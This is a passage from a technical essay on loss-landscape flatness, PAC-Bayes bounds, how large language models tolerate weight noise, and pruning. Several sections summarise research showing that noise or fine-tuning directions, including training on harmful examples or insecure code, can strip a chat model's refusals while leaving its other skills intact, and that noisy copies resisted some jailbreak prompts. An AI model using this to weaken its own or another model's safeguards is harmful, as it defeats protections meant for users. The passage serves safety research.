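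The usual reply to Dinh, shown in the last row of the table, is to make the noise on each weight proportional to that weight, which degrades both versions equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues use such a measure, called adaptive sharpness, and prove that rescaling the weights does not change it if the network's outputs stay the same. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gets a similar result by multiplying the curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the example, the curvatures then sum to 4 for both networks.

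Proportional measures still depend on the size of the network's outputs. If a classifier already gets every training example right, enlarging its last layer makes it more confident, which drives the loss and the measured sharpness towards zero without changing any answer. Ordinary training has the same effect. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), a network that had reached 100% training accuracy kept getting flatter with further training, although the function it computed stayed the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also calculate sharpness after rescaling the network's outputs to a standard size.

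### PAC-Bayes bounds

Why should a network that tolerates noise also do well on new examples? The most precise answer comes from PAC-Bayes theory, whose first three letters stand for "probably approximately correct". Before looking at the data, choose a reference distribution over weights, such as a bell curve centred on the random starting weights θ₀. After training, consider the trained weights θ with noise of scale σ added. For errors between 0 and 1 and n training examples, a standard form of the theorem holds with 95% probability over the draw of those examples:

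average true error with noise ≤ average training error with noise + √((KL + ln(40√n)) / 2n)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the reference distribution also has scale σ,

KL = ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2σ²

where ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the distance that the weights moved in training.

Suppose training used 50,000 examples and moved the weights a distance of 10. If the network withstands noise only up to σ = 0.01, KL is 500,000 and the square root is about 2.2, so the bound guarantees nothing, because an error can't exceed 1. If it withstands σ = 0.1, KL is 5,000 and the noisy network's true error is at most about 0.22 above its training error. Choosing σ after training loosens the bound slightly, because the theorem then has to hold for many possible values at once.

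The distance matters as much as the noise. For this reason, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues argue in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) that sharpness alone cannot ensure generalization and must be considered together with the size of the weights. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) likewise splits the bound into the average rise in loss under noise and the divergence from the reference distribution.

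The theorem bounds the average error of noisy copies of a network. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) describes this as a gap between the theory and its usual purpose, since people generally want to know about the original network. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which introduced a way of training networks to tolerate weight changes, closes the gap by assuming that noise does not lower the test error on average. It adds that this should hold at the end of training but need not hold everywhere. The assumption is unnecessary for anyone who plans to use noisy copies, because the bound already applies to them.

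The guarantee also doesn't hold in reverse. High noise tolerance in a network whose weights haven't moved far implies good results on new data, but a network can get good results on new data with low tolerance, as the one with weights (10, 0.1) does.

### Whether flatter networks do better

A bound can be true and still rank networks badly. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that a 2020 study by Jiang and others found a strong correlation between flatness and generalization across many small image networks, and that Dziugaite and others criticized its method that year for hiding failures. Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested larger and more modern networks. They searched for the worst change to the weights when each weight could move by up to a small percentage of its own size, 0.2% in the main image experiments.

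A rank correlation summarizes each experiment. The flatter network in a randomly chosen pair has the lower error 65% of the time if the correlation is 0.3, and half the time if it is zero.

For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with error rates from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was near zero or negative. For 50 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it never exceeded 0.04. Another 400 smaller networks were trained to nearly perfect training accuracy, which should have suited the theory. Among the 200 of these that were conventional image networks, flatness predicted accuracy within groups that shared the same training recipe, but across all 200 the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with another. Among the other 200, which were transformers, there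 was no strong positive correlation even within groups, and networks with a tenfold difference in sharpness could have the same error.

The most relevant result for altered copies comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied the base model and 71 versions that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet. The flatter versions did consistently worse on unusual pictures, such as sketches. The probable reason is the size of the training steps. Larger steps led to flatter minima, but they also moved the copy further from the original features, which came from a much larger dataset and worked better on unfamiliar pictures.

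Andriushchenko and colleagues doubt that any single measure could work for every kind of data. In a simple model they analyze mathematically, average curvature is the right predictor when the correct answer depends on a few inputs, and worst-case curvature is suitable when it depends on many inputs about equally.

This is evidence against flatness as a predictor of accuracy on new data. It does not affect the connection between flatness and noise tolerance, because that connection can be calculated for small weight changes.

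Researchers still disagree about whether flatness predicts generalization. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) finds that both sharp and flat networks can generalize perfectly in artificial tasks, and suggests reading sharpness as a sign of how complicated the learned function is. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) holds that the rescaling objection still casts significant doubt on flatness as a predictor. But *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure and claims that it correlates strongly with generalization. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) cites a study of grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. The study found that networks kept away from flat solutions took significantly longer to generalize. Because the researchers intervened in training,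 this is better evidence of a causal role than a correlation between finished networks, though only for the unusual case of delayed generalization.

### The volume around a trained network

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) also returns to the original idea of measuring a flat region by its volume. The region it measures contains the nearby weight settings that can be reached from the trained weights in a straight line while the KL divergence between the modified network's output probabilities and the trained network's, averaged over a set of inputs, stays below a small threshold, usually 0.01. The paper then estimates the probability that weights drawn at random from the initialization distribution land in this region. This avoids the problem of the infinite strip, because a probability is finite even when the region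 is unbounded.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume by picking a random direction, searching for the distance at which the threshold is reached, and repeating. Volume in n dimensions scales with the nth power of distance, so rare directions with long distances dominate the average. Random sampling mostly misses them, which makes the raw estimate far too small. In the million-weight example, a typical random direction reaches a given rise in loss at a distance set by the mean curvature, 0.002, half of which comes from the 100 sharp directions. The volume depends instead on the geometric mean of the curvatures, which is barely above 0.001. The true average radius is therefore about 1.41 times the typical measured one, and the raw estimate is too small by a factor of about 1.41 to the millionth power, a number with about 150,000 digits. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling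 flatter directions more often, using statistics that the training program already keeps.

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability for Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, at one in 10 to the power of 360 million. Written out at 32 bits per weight, the whole model takes only about 300 million decimal digits, so the figure can't be a count of the precision the weights need. One likely reason for the excess is that the method still underestimates the volume. Another is that trained weights may lie far from the usual starting values, which makes them improbable however much noise they tolerate. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

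The comparisons between networks are more useful than the absolute numbers. The region around Pythia 31M shrank throughout training, rapidly at first and then at a steadier rate. Scherlis and Belrose also trained two image networks, one normally and the other with an added penalty for doing well on a set of held-out images. The second network fitted its training data but generalized worse. Its region was the larger of the two until its errors on the held-out images began to diverge, but ended up smaller.

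They also varied the threshold, which tests the second-order estimate. If the loss curves like a parabola, doubling the distance quadruples the change in behavior, and the volume grows as the threshold to the power n/2. Pythia's volume grew at roughly this rate. They measured KL divergence rather than training loss, but the two have closely related curvatures.

However, a large volume doesn't guarantee tolerance to random noise, because a few sharp directions can greatly increase the harm from noise while having little visible effect on the volume. If the 100 sharp curvatures in the example doubled from 10 to 20, noise would do 50% more harm. The volume would shrink by 15 orders of magnitude, which is negligible compared with the raw estimate's error of 150,000 orders of magnitude.

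### An average over many skills

The curvatures above all describe the training loss, which is averaged over the training data and, like an average test score, can hide the disappearance of a rare skill. If noise raises the loss by 5 on one token in 10,000, the average rises by only 0.0005, half the increase that harmless-looking noise caused in the worked example, so the template would look flat in that direction. The loss can also rise without any skill disappearing, as when a copy becomes less confident but still ranks every answer in the same order.

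The 50 BERT copies are a real example of models with nearly equal average scores but different skills. They came from a set of 100 that researchers fine-tuned on the same examples, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 scored almost the same on ordinary test questions, but their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on one group of questions from HANS, a test built to expose shortcuts in reasoning about sentences.

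One could instead measure the region for each skill separately. Scherlis and Belrose suggest calculating the volume on a narrow set of inputs, such as maths problems, rather than on general text. They speculate that this might indicate how hard a model finds the problems, but they did not try it.

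## Random noise and targeted changes of the same size

Testing each skill shows which ones a noisy copy loses, while the curvature of the training loss does not. Chen and colleagues added noise to three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a model from the French company Mistral. They tested general knowledge with MMLU, maths with GSM8K, and coding with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They also used AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, to test whether the models still refused, as chat models learn to do in fine-tuning. The models had to write out their answers, and each answer counted as a success or a failure.

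Chen and colleagues raised the noise scale σ in steps while reusing the same random numbers, so the copies lie on a straight line leading away from the template. Lines in other random directions gave nearly identical results.

The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's coding scores. The lengths and relative sizes come from the formulas given earlier, assuming a typical weight of 0.02.

| Noise scale σ | Coding score | Length of the change | Relative size |
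|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 | 84 | 0.05 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 | 167 | 0.10 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 | 251 | 0.15 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 | 335 | 0.20 |
| 0.0045 | 0.54 | 376 | 0.225 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 | 418 | 0.25 |
| 0.0055 | 0.11 | 460 | 0.275 |
| 0.006 | 0 | 502 | 0.30 |

The coding score hardly changes up to σ = 0.002. It falls gradually to 0.74 at σ = 0.004, then drops sharply to zero at σ = 0.006. At σ = 0.005, the noise scale of Gan and Isola's main measurements, the model has lost about half its coding score. The scores for the other three abilities are flatter at low noise. The model refuses every harmful request up to σ = 0.001, and its scores stay at 0.84 in maths and 0.76 in general knowledge up to σ = 0.0015.

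HumanEval is a small test, so a fall from 0.88 to 0.86 is about three problems and could easily be chance. The test is also too small to establish that a copy on the plateau has kept its skill to within 2 points. If 5% of the answers changed and the scores came out equal, the paired 95% interval would still be ±3.4 points. The fall to 0.80 at σ = 0.003 is about 13 problems. That is three standard errors if 12% of the answers changed, so the copy has measurably degraded.

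Chen and colleagues compared six Qwen2.5 models and found that larger ones have wider basins. The smallest, with half a billion weights, has no clear plateau, and its scores decline smoothly from the start. The 7-billion-weight model has a clear plateau, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin is nearly twice as wide, measured by the noise scale σ. Because the 32-billion-weight model also has 4.6 times as many weights, noise with twice the σ changes its weights by a vector about 4.3 times as long as in the 7-billion-weight model.

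Harder tasks had narrower basins. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, coding failed before general knowledge did. Refusal lasted as long as general knowledge in these two models but failed much earlier in the Mistral model. MMLU had a wider basin than GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The pattern also held in three models that take images as input, where reading text in an image survived more noise than answering questions about charts or refusing harmful requests.

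Chen and colleagues suggest that training reaches flat regions more easily on simple tasks. Task length may be a simpler explanation for much of the pattern. A multiple-choice answer can depend on a single choice of letter, while a program has to be right at nearly every step, so a small rise in the error rate per step reduces success more on the longer task.

### How wide the basin is

Chen and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the width of Qwen2.5-7B's basin. They use σ = 0.003 when comparing the basin with fine-tuning distances. From a statistical test of refusal, they conclude with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions at σ = 0.01, and more than 65% at σ = 0.02, leave the score exactly at its best. In an appendix they give 0.03 as the noise scale behind their theoretical results, but they use 0.003 in the theory section's worked example.

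The raw scores don't support the larger figures. The refusal score stayed constant only up to σ = 0.001, and the coding score had reached zero by 0.006. If the typical weight is 0.02, noise with σ = 0.03 would be one and a half times as large as the weights, so that figure looks like a misplaced decimal point. The description of the statistical test also mentions noise only up to 0.003, which couldn't support a conclusion about 0.01.

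The figure of 0.01 is harder to dismiss, because Chen and colleagues also print answers from copies with that much noise. They asked the original and nine noisy copies for help breaking into a government database. All ten refused in fluent English, most in different words, although the models chose their words without randomness. A model could perhaps write a fluent refusal and still fail every programming problem. The two experiments may also have scaled the noise differently.

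The table of coding scores is the safest guide because it shows the result at each step. The coding plateau ends at around σ = 0.002. Chen and colleagues use a radius of 0.003 for the whole model, which is outside that plateau. A single radius hides the differences between abilities.

### Scores that slope and scores that drop

An earlier study found no plateau in capabilities. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) added noise to the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 and tested it on three MMLU subjects (abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy). Scores declined gradually as the noise grew, with some bumps. The foreign policy score was slightly higher at a relative noise size of 0.15 than for the original model, but two of the three subjects have only 100 test questions each, so a bump of a few points is weak evidence that noise helped.

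Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two groups scored their tests. In a likelihood test, the evaluator supplies the possible answers and measures the probability the model gives each one. In a generated-answer test, the model writes its own answer, one token at a time, and the evaluator checks whether it is right.

A small calculation shows how the same damage can look gradual on one measure and sudden on the other. Suppose that at every step, the right token's log-odds over the next most likely token (the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities) are 4, which gives the right token a probability of 98%. Noise in the weights shifts these log-odds by a random amount whose standard deviation s is proportional to σ. The model picks the wrong token if the shift pushes the log-odds below zero, and the answer fails if any of its 100 tokens is wrong.

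| Standard deviation of the shift, s | Average loss per token | Answers with all 100 tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.029 | 99.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.049 | 68% |
| 2 | 0.086 | 10% |

At s = 1, the loss has risen by 60%, but only about one answer in 300 has failed. Doubling the noise makes nine answers in ten fail.

Chen and colleagues tested their explanation on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's curve was smooth on a likelihood benchmark but had a flat bottom and a steep edge on generated answers. This supports their explanation, but the two studies also differed in their models, noise scaling and test sizes. Even a test that picks the most probable of four letters marks each question right or wrong, so some of the slope that Peng and colleagues saw must come from questions with different margins failing at different noise levels.

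The calculation also makes real models look more fragile than they are, because an answer can change its wording and stay right. Chen and colleagues cite the noisy copies' reworded refusals as evidence that a model can stay in the basin even when its exact tokens change. They don't claim to know why the basin exists, but one of their suggestions is that large networks have many equivalent weight settings, which may fill nearly the whole space around a trained network. For instance, the query and key matrices in attention can rotate together without changing the result.

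Rotations alone can't explain why a network tolerates random noise. Each attention head in Qwen2.5-7B projects vectors of length 3,584 down to length 128. Its query and key matrices together have about 917,000 weights, but only 8,128 independent rotations leave their product unchanged. Less than 1% of the directions in weight space are harmless for this reason, and random noise points almost entirely along the others.

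Badkur and Dak's study of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B provides the clearest warning about likelihood tests. They set the noise separately for each weight matrix. Their σ must be a fraction of the size of the matrix's own weights, because an absolute σ of 0.2 would be about ten times the size of a typical weight. When they varied only the scoring method, they found that the difference between likelihood and generated answers caused most of the pattern that had seemed to show that different parts of the network support different abilities.

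The most extreme test added noise with σ = 2 to the attention weights of one late layer. On MMLU, the model kept 47.4% of its likelihood score, but 4.4% of its score when it had to write out its answers. The graders could not find an answer in its written responses to 93.1% of the questions.

Even 47.4% overstates how much capability the model kept. If the original scored about 66% (an assumed figure), the damaged model scored about 31%, and guessing among four options would give 25%. A model that can no longer produce useful text can still get a partial score on a likelihood test, so anyone who uses one to check altered copies may pass some that can't do the job.

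### Skills that fail at different distances

At σ = 0.2, Badkur and Dak's noisy models kept 82.2% of their score on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as limits on length or format, but only 45.1% on GSM8K, a maths test. The difference between the abilities was statistically significant (p = 0.033). This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that harder tasks have narrower basins. Mediocre text can still satisfy a format instruction, but a single wrong step makes a maths answer wrong.

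Refusal scores varied much more between noisy copies than capability scores did, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of 67.6%, compared with under 13%. This much variation would arise if about two thirds of the copies refused every harmful request and the rest refused none. Badkur and Dak don't report such a split, but it would be expected if refusal drops sharply past some threshold and the noise leaves the copies close to it.

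Peng and colleagues had already found such an edge in four chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, which they tested on 80 harmful requests. They scaled the noise to each layer's weights, so a noise level of 0.25 changes every layer by 25% of its size. All four models kept refusing while the noise was small, then abruptly stopped as it grew. The noise level at which they stopped varied between models, and the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 kept refusing over a wider range of noise than the 7-billion-weight version.

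Loss of refusal and loss of language are easy to confuse in such tests. Peng and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained one of a list of typical phrases, so a garbled answer counted as a failure to refuse. They therefore also had a second model judge the answers, which gave a similar curve, and measured how fluent the noisy models were. Llama 2 remained fluent up to a noise level of about 0.4, so over some range of noise it wrote well but no longer refused.

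Changes that move a model the same distance from the original can cause different damage. Peng and colleagues showed this with two copies of Llama 2, adding random numbers to the weights of one and subtracting the same numbers from the other, at a noise level of 0.25. They then gave both copies a simple question about a company's spending and a harmful request.

| Copy | Spending question | Harmful request |
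|---|---|---|
| Original | Right answer | Refused |
| Noise subtracted (−0.25) | Right answer | Complied |
| Noise added (+0.25) | Claimed that information was missing | Refused |
| Either, at a noise level of 0.5 | Gibberish | Gibberish |

Each copy lost a skill that the other kept. A single example of each kind proves little about the rates, but it shows that copies at equal distance from a template can lose different skills.

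The width of the refusal basin also depended on the system prompt, the text an operator places before the user's message. Peng and colleagues summarized each basin by the average share of requests that did not succeed, over noise levels up to 0.5 in both directions. For the first version of Mistral's 7-billion-weight chat model, this average was 74% with the default system prompt and 21% without a system prompt.

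Peng and colleagues tested Llama 2 with six prompts that other researchers had developed to get past its refusals. Four worked on the original model, but some copies with a little noise added to their weights were considerably safer against them. Adding noise could therefore help defend a model, since its copies may not share the original's weaknesses. However, six prompts is a very small sample, and Peng and colleagues note that attackers could develop prompts against the original and several noisy copies at once.

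### The most harmful direction

Chen and colleagues also searched each model for the most harmful direction and made a change in that direction of the same length as the random noise. All three models had already lost every ability at the smallest step plotted, so the curves for the different abilities overlap. The experiment therefore gives only an upper limit on the distance at which a targeted change destroys a model. The true distance could be much shorter, as the curvature calculation for an imaginary network with a few sharp directions suggested.

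Can a model's tolerance to noise guarantee anything about targeted changes? Chen and colleagues apply a method called randomized smoothing, which gives a limited answer. Let s(θ) be the average score of the network with weights θ after adding noise of scale σ. For any other network with weights θ₁, whatever the direction of the change,

s(θ₁) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s(θ)) − ‖θ₁ − θ‖ / σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard normal distribution is below x, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ‖θ₁ − θ‖ is the distance between the two networks' weights.

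The formula compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around each network. Both clouds have a spread of σ in every direction, so they differ only along the line joining their centres. In the worst case, the copies that fail are all those past some point on this line. If 90% of the first cloud's copies still work, that point is 1.28σ from the cloud's centre. Moving the centre a distance D towards the point leaves a share Φ(1.28 − D/σ) of the copies working.

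With σ = 0.003 and an average noisy score of 0.9, the guaranteed score is 0.83 at a distance of 0.001, 0.61 at 0.003 and 0.02 at 0.01. In a model with 7 billion weights, the noise itself has a length of 251, about 25,000 times the distance at which the guarantee has almost vanished. The gap is this large because the noise has a spread of only σ in any one direction, while its length combines contributions from 7 billion directions.

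The guarantee is also limited to the changed network with fresh noise added, so it doesn't cover how well the changed network works by itself. Chen and colleagues give 0.01 as the size of the guaranteed region, and none of the fine-tuning runs they measured stayed inside it.

### Fine-tuning compared with noise

Fine-tuning changes the weights in a direction that is neither random nor the most harmful. Chen and colleagues took three changes that fine-tuning had made to Qwen2.5-7B, scaled each to the same size as the random noise, and tested models at points along the way. The direction towards Alibaba's own 1M version behaved like random noise. The direction of fine-tuning on Alpaca, whose instructions differ more from the model's earlier training data, had a narrower and sharper basin. Moving the weights in the direction of fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly removed the model's refusals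 but left its maths, general knowledge and coding intact.

Chen and colleagues found a similar split with data from Betley and colleagues, who had fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws and found that the models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Chen and colleagues compared the direction of this training with that of training on secure code. General knowledge survived equally well in both directions, but refusal had a much narrower basin in the insecure-code direction.

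Most of the distances Chen and colleagues measured are shorter than the radius of 251. The official chat version of Qwen2.5-7B is only 26 from the base model, which had not yet been trained to hold conversations. Alpaca runs with larger training steps than those described earlier moved the weights by 38 and 101. Chen and colleagues conclude that common kinds of fine-tuning stay within the basin.

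One of Chen and colleagues' measurements doesn't fit this conclusion. The version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek is a distance of 359 from its starting point, well outside the radius. They list the same radius for this model as for Qwen2.5-7B, though it was pretrained separately and its real basin might be wider or narrower.

A model's behavior can also change while its weights stay inside the radius. The base and chat versions are 26 apart, a tenth of the radius, yet Chen and colleagues describe base models as unable to hold a conversation. They also cite Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca data raised its share of harmful answers from 5.5% to 31.8%. The radius describes random directions, whereas training changes the weights in directions that alter what the model does.

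Chen and colleagues argue that random noise should set an upper limit on the harm from fine-tuning on similar data, because such training is meant to improve the model and should do less damage than noise. Their result for the 1M version is consistent with this. The limit can fail when the new data differ from the old, as in their Alpaca result, where changing the weights in the Alpaca direction caused damage sooner than noise did.

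### Single weights, neurons and memory errors

A harmful change can involve very few weights. In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported that some language models depend on individual "super weights", and that removing one can severely damage the whole model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) repeated the test and confirmed the effect in OLMo, a family of open models, and in other models from Yu's original set, but found no such effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it. Size alone doesn't identify super weights, since the largest weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B, and removing them did no harm. The test covered only the largest weights, so it doesn't rule out critical weights elsewhere in these models.

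Random noise rarely does this kind of damage because it changes each weight only slightly. Removing a weight of 0.83 is a change of length 0.83. Noise with σ = 0.003 on a billion weights has a length of about 95, more than a hundred times as long, but the model can tolerate it because it moves that weight by only about 0.4% of its value.

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found similar weak points among neurons, the single units of a network. In 21 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, they looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal raised perplexity at least tenfold. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

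| Model | Neurons removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1.6 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61 | 1,280 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.4 | 807 |

Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so guessing evenly among them would give a perplexity of about 128,000. After seven neurons were removed, Llama-3.3-70B's perplexity was about thirty times higher than that, which means it was confidently wrong. The last two models in the table were damaged much less, even though more neurons were removed. The slides that Qin and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, give a range of 3 to 10 neurons, which leaves out these cases.

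The damage came suddenly. When one 70-billion-weight model was asked for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 74% after losing one critical neuron and 46% after losing two, and "Paris" still ranked first. Losing the third reduced the probability to 0.0005%, and more than 30,000 other tokens ranked higher. Most of the critical neurons were in the first and last layers, in the part of each layer that compresses its results back into the main signal.

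Three models with 70 or 72 billion weights scored zero on seven tests, including maths, coding and factual questions, after their critical neurons were removed. The tests probably understated the original models' abilities, because Llama-3.3-70B solved only 30% of HumanEval problems before the damage, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B solved 88% in Chen's experiments. But a low starting score doesn't explain zeros on all seven tests, and the rise in perplexity shows that the models could no longer predict ordinary text.

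Qin and colleagues found critical neurons in Qwen2.5 and Gemma models, the same families in which the later test of super weights found exceptions. Both results can hold because a model may rely heavily on a few neurons without any one of its largest weights being essential.

Hardware faults can also alter single weights. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, five for the exponent (the power of two that sets the weight's size) and ten for the fraction. If a memory error flips the last bit of the fraction, the weight changes by less than 0.1%. An error in the sign bit turns 0.02 into −0.02, which is a large change to that weight but negligible for a network that can tolerate a 10% change in all its weights at once. An error in the exponent can be far worse. In the most extreme case, it multiplies the weight by 65,536 and turns 0.02 into about 1,311. This change to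 a single weight is five times the length of the noise vector that defines Chen's basin. A noise scale measured with bell-curve noise therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will tolerate such an error.

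## Removing weights

Engineers who prune a network look for the opposite of a worst-case direction. They try to delete as many weights as possible while doing as little harm as possible. They want a smaller network that needs less computation, but their results also show how large a change in a well-chosen direction a network can tolerate.

Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. Scattered removal deletes single weights throughout the matrices, which allows the finest choice of what to delete. Removing whole neurons, attention heads or layers instead makes it easier to speed up the network on ordinary hardware.

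### Choosing which weights to delete

The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the smallest weights. In 1989, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, argued that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance and estimated the effect of each deletion on the loss instead. Deleting weight k changes it by −w_k. Putting that change into the second-order formula for the rise in loss, and dropping the slopes and the interactions between weights, leaves

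s_k = ½ H_kk w_k²

or half the curvature times the squared weight. They called this the weight's saliency. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, and a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.01 has a saliency of 0.005, so the larger weight is the one to delete.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss follows a parabola as a weight is moved to zero, and that the harms from separate deletions add up. Le Cun and colleagues tested it on a network with 2,578 adjustable weights that read handwritten digits. The summed saliencies predicted the rise in training error well for the first 800 or so deletions, about 30% of the weights, but underestimated it after that. Deleting the smallest weights first did more harm, and random deletion did so much that its curve would not fit on the same plot. When they retrained the network after deleting, they could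 remove about 60% of the weights with almost no change in error on training or test data.

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the assumption that deletions don't interact. Suppose two inputs to a unit always have the same value x, and their weights are 0.5 and 0.3, so the output is 0.8x. Deleting the second weight cuts the output to 0.5x, but raising the first weight to 0.8 restores it. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses all the second derivatives, including those that describe such interactions, and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion.

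The full calculation takes far too much computation for a language model. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) made an approximate version practical by treating each layer separately. Their program runs sample text, called calibration text, through the model and records each layer's inputs. It then deletes some of the layer's weights and adjusts the rest so that the layer's outputs on that text change as little as possible. Using 128 passages of web text, it pruned a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on one graphics processor.

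An even simpler rule comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. Their method, Wanda, scores the weight that connects input j to output i by

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the length of the list of values that input j takes over the calibration text. Wanda then deletes the lowest-scoring weights among those feeding the same output and leaves the rest as they were.

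The score is another form of the 1989 formula. Deleting W_ij changes output i at each token by W_ij times input j, so the squared error in the layer's output, summed over the text, is W_ij² · ‖X_j‖². This equals half the curvature of that error times the squared weight. The 1989 formula is the same, except that it uses the curvature of the training loss.

### Sparsity as a distance

Deleting a random share q of the weights removes about a share q of their summed squares, so the relative size of the change is √q. Deleting the smallest weights is a much shorter change. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the smallest share q are those within t standard deviations of zero, where t is the point that encloses a share q of the curve, and

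relative size = √(q − 2t · φ(t))

Here φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t. If half the weights are deleted, t is 0.67, and those weights account for about 7% of the weight vector's squared length.

| Share of weights deleted | Relative size, smallest first | Relative size, at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.71 |
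| 70% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.95 |

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, so it changes a layer's weights the least for a given number of zeros. Wanda and SparseGPT change the weights at least as much, because they sometimes remove larger ones and SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights, but they do far less harm. At 50% sparsity, Frantar and Alistarh found that magnitude pruning cut the average accuracy of OPT-175B, an open model from Meta, from 70.3% to 31.1%, while SparseGPT left it at 70.5%.

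Which weights are deleted can matter even when the total change is small. When Sun and colleagues deleted the smallest 20% of the weights in OPT-13B, a method called magnitude pruning, perplexity rose from about 10 to about 9,000, although the change has a relative size of only 0.07 if the weights follow a bell curve. Their own method, Wanda, deleted the same number of weights and left perplexity at 10.07. To explain the difference, they point to a few inputs inside large language models whose values are about 100 times the typical size. A small weight on such an input carries as much signal as a weight 100 times larger elsewhere, but magnitude pruning deletes it because it ignores the size of the input.

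Qwen2.5-7B kept its coding score under random noise with an estimated relative size of 0.10, which is larger than the change that ruined OPT-13B. Part of the difference may come from the models, since noise also disturbs the weights that multiply very large inputs, and OPT-13B may tolerate little noise.

### How much scattered removal costs

The table gives average accuracy at 50% sparsity without retraining, across seven tests for the LLaMA models and five for OPT-175B. The models date from 2022 and 2023.

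| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.9% | 54.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.1% | 60.9% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| OPT-175B | 70.3% | 31.1% | 70.5% | – |

The largest models lost almost nothing on these tests. Removing more weights eventually breaks a network, whatever the method. At 70% sparsity, Wanda raised LLaMA-7B's perplexity from 5.7 to 84.5, and adjusting the surviving weights lowered it only to 29.7.

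Restricting the choice of weights makes removal more harmful. Some processors run faster when exactly two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Under that rule, LLaMA-7B scored 48.5% after pruning with Wanda, compared with 54.2% when Wanda could choose freely within each output. Removing whole neurons did even more damage. Sun and colleagues tried four ways of ranking neurons by their outputs. Deleting the lowest-ranked 10% raised perplexity to 16.4 under the best ranking and to more than 160 under each of the others. The deleted neurons may also have included some of the critical ones that can ruin a model's performance on their own.

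Retraining recovers much of the accuracy lost to pruning. Sun and colleagues pruned half of LLaMA-7B's weights with Wanda, kept the deleted weights at zero and trained the rest on general web text. Three days of this training on four processors raised accuracy from 54.2% to 58.2%, about two thirds of the way back to the original 60.0%. Training only a small adapter for 12 hours on one processor raised it to 56.5%.

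Retraining works for the same reason as the adjustment in the two-input example. The surviving weights already compute nearly the right answer, and many of them receive inputs that overlap with those of the deleted weights, so small changes can restore much of the lost signal. SparseGPT makes these adjustments one layer at a time on a small sample of text, while retraining adjusts all the layers together to reduce the error in the model's final output. However, some of the gain may be new learning that would also have helped the original model, and comparing a retrained copy with an original that had no further training can't separate this from recovery.

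### Removing whole layers

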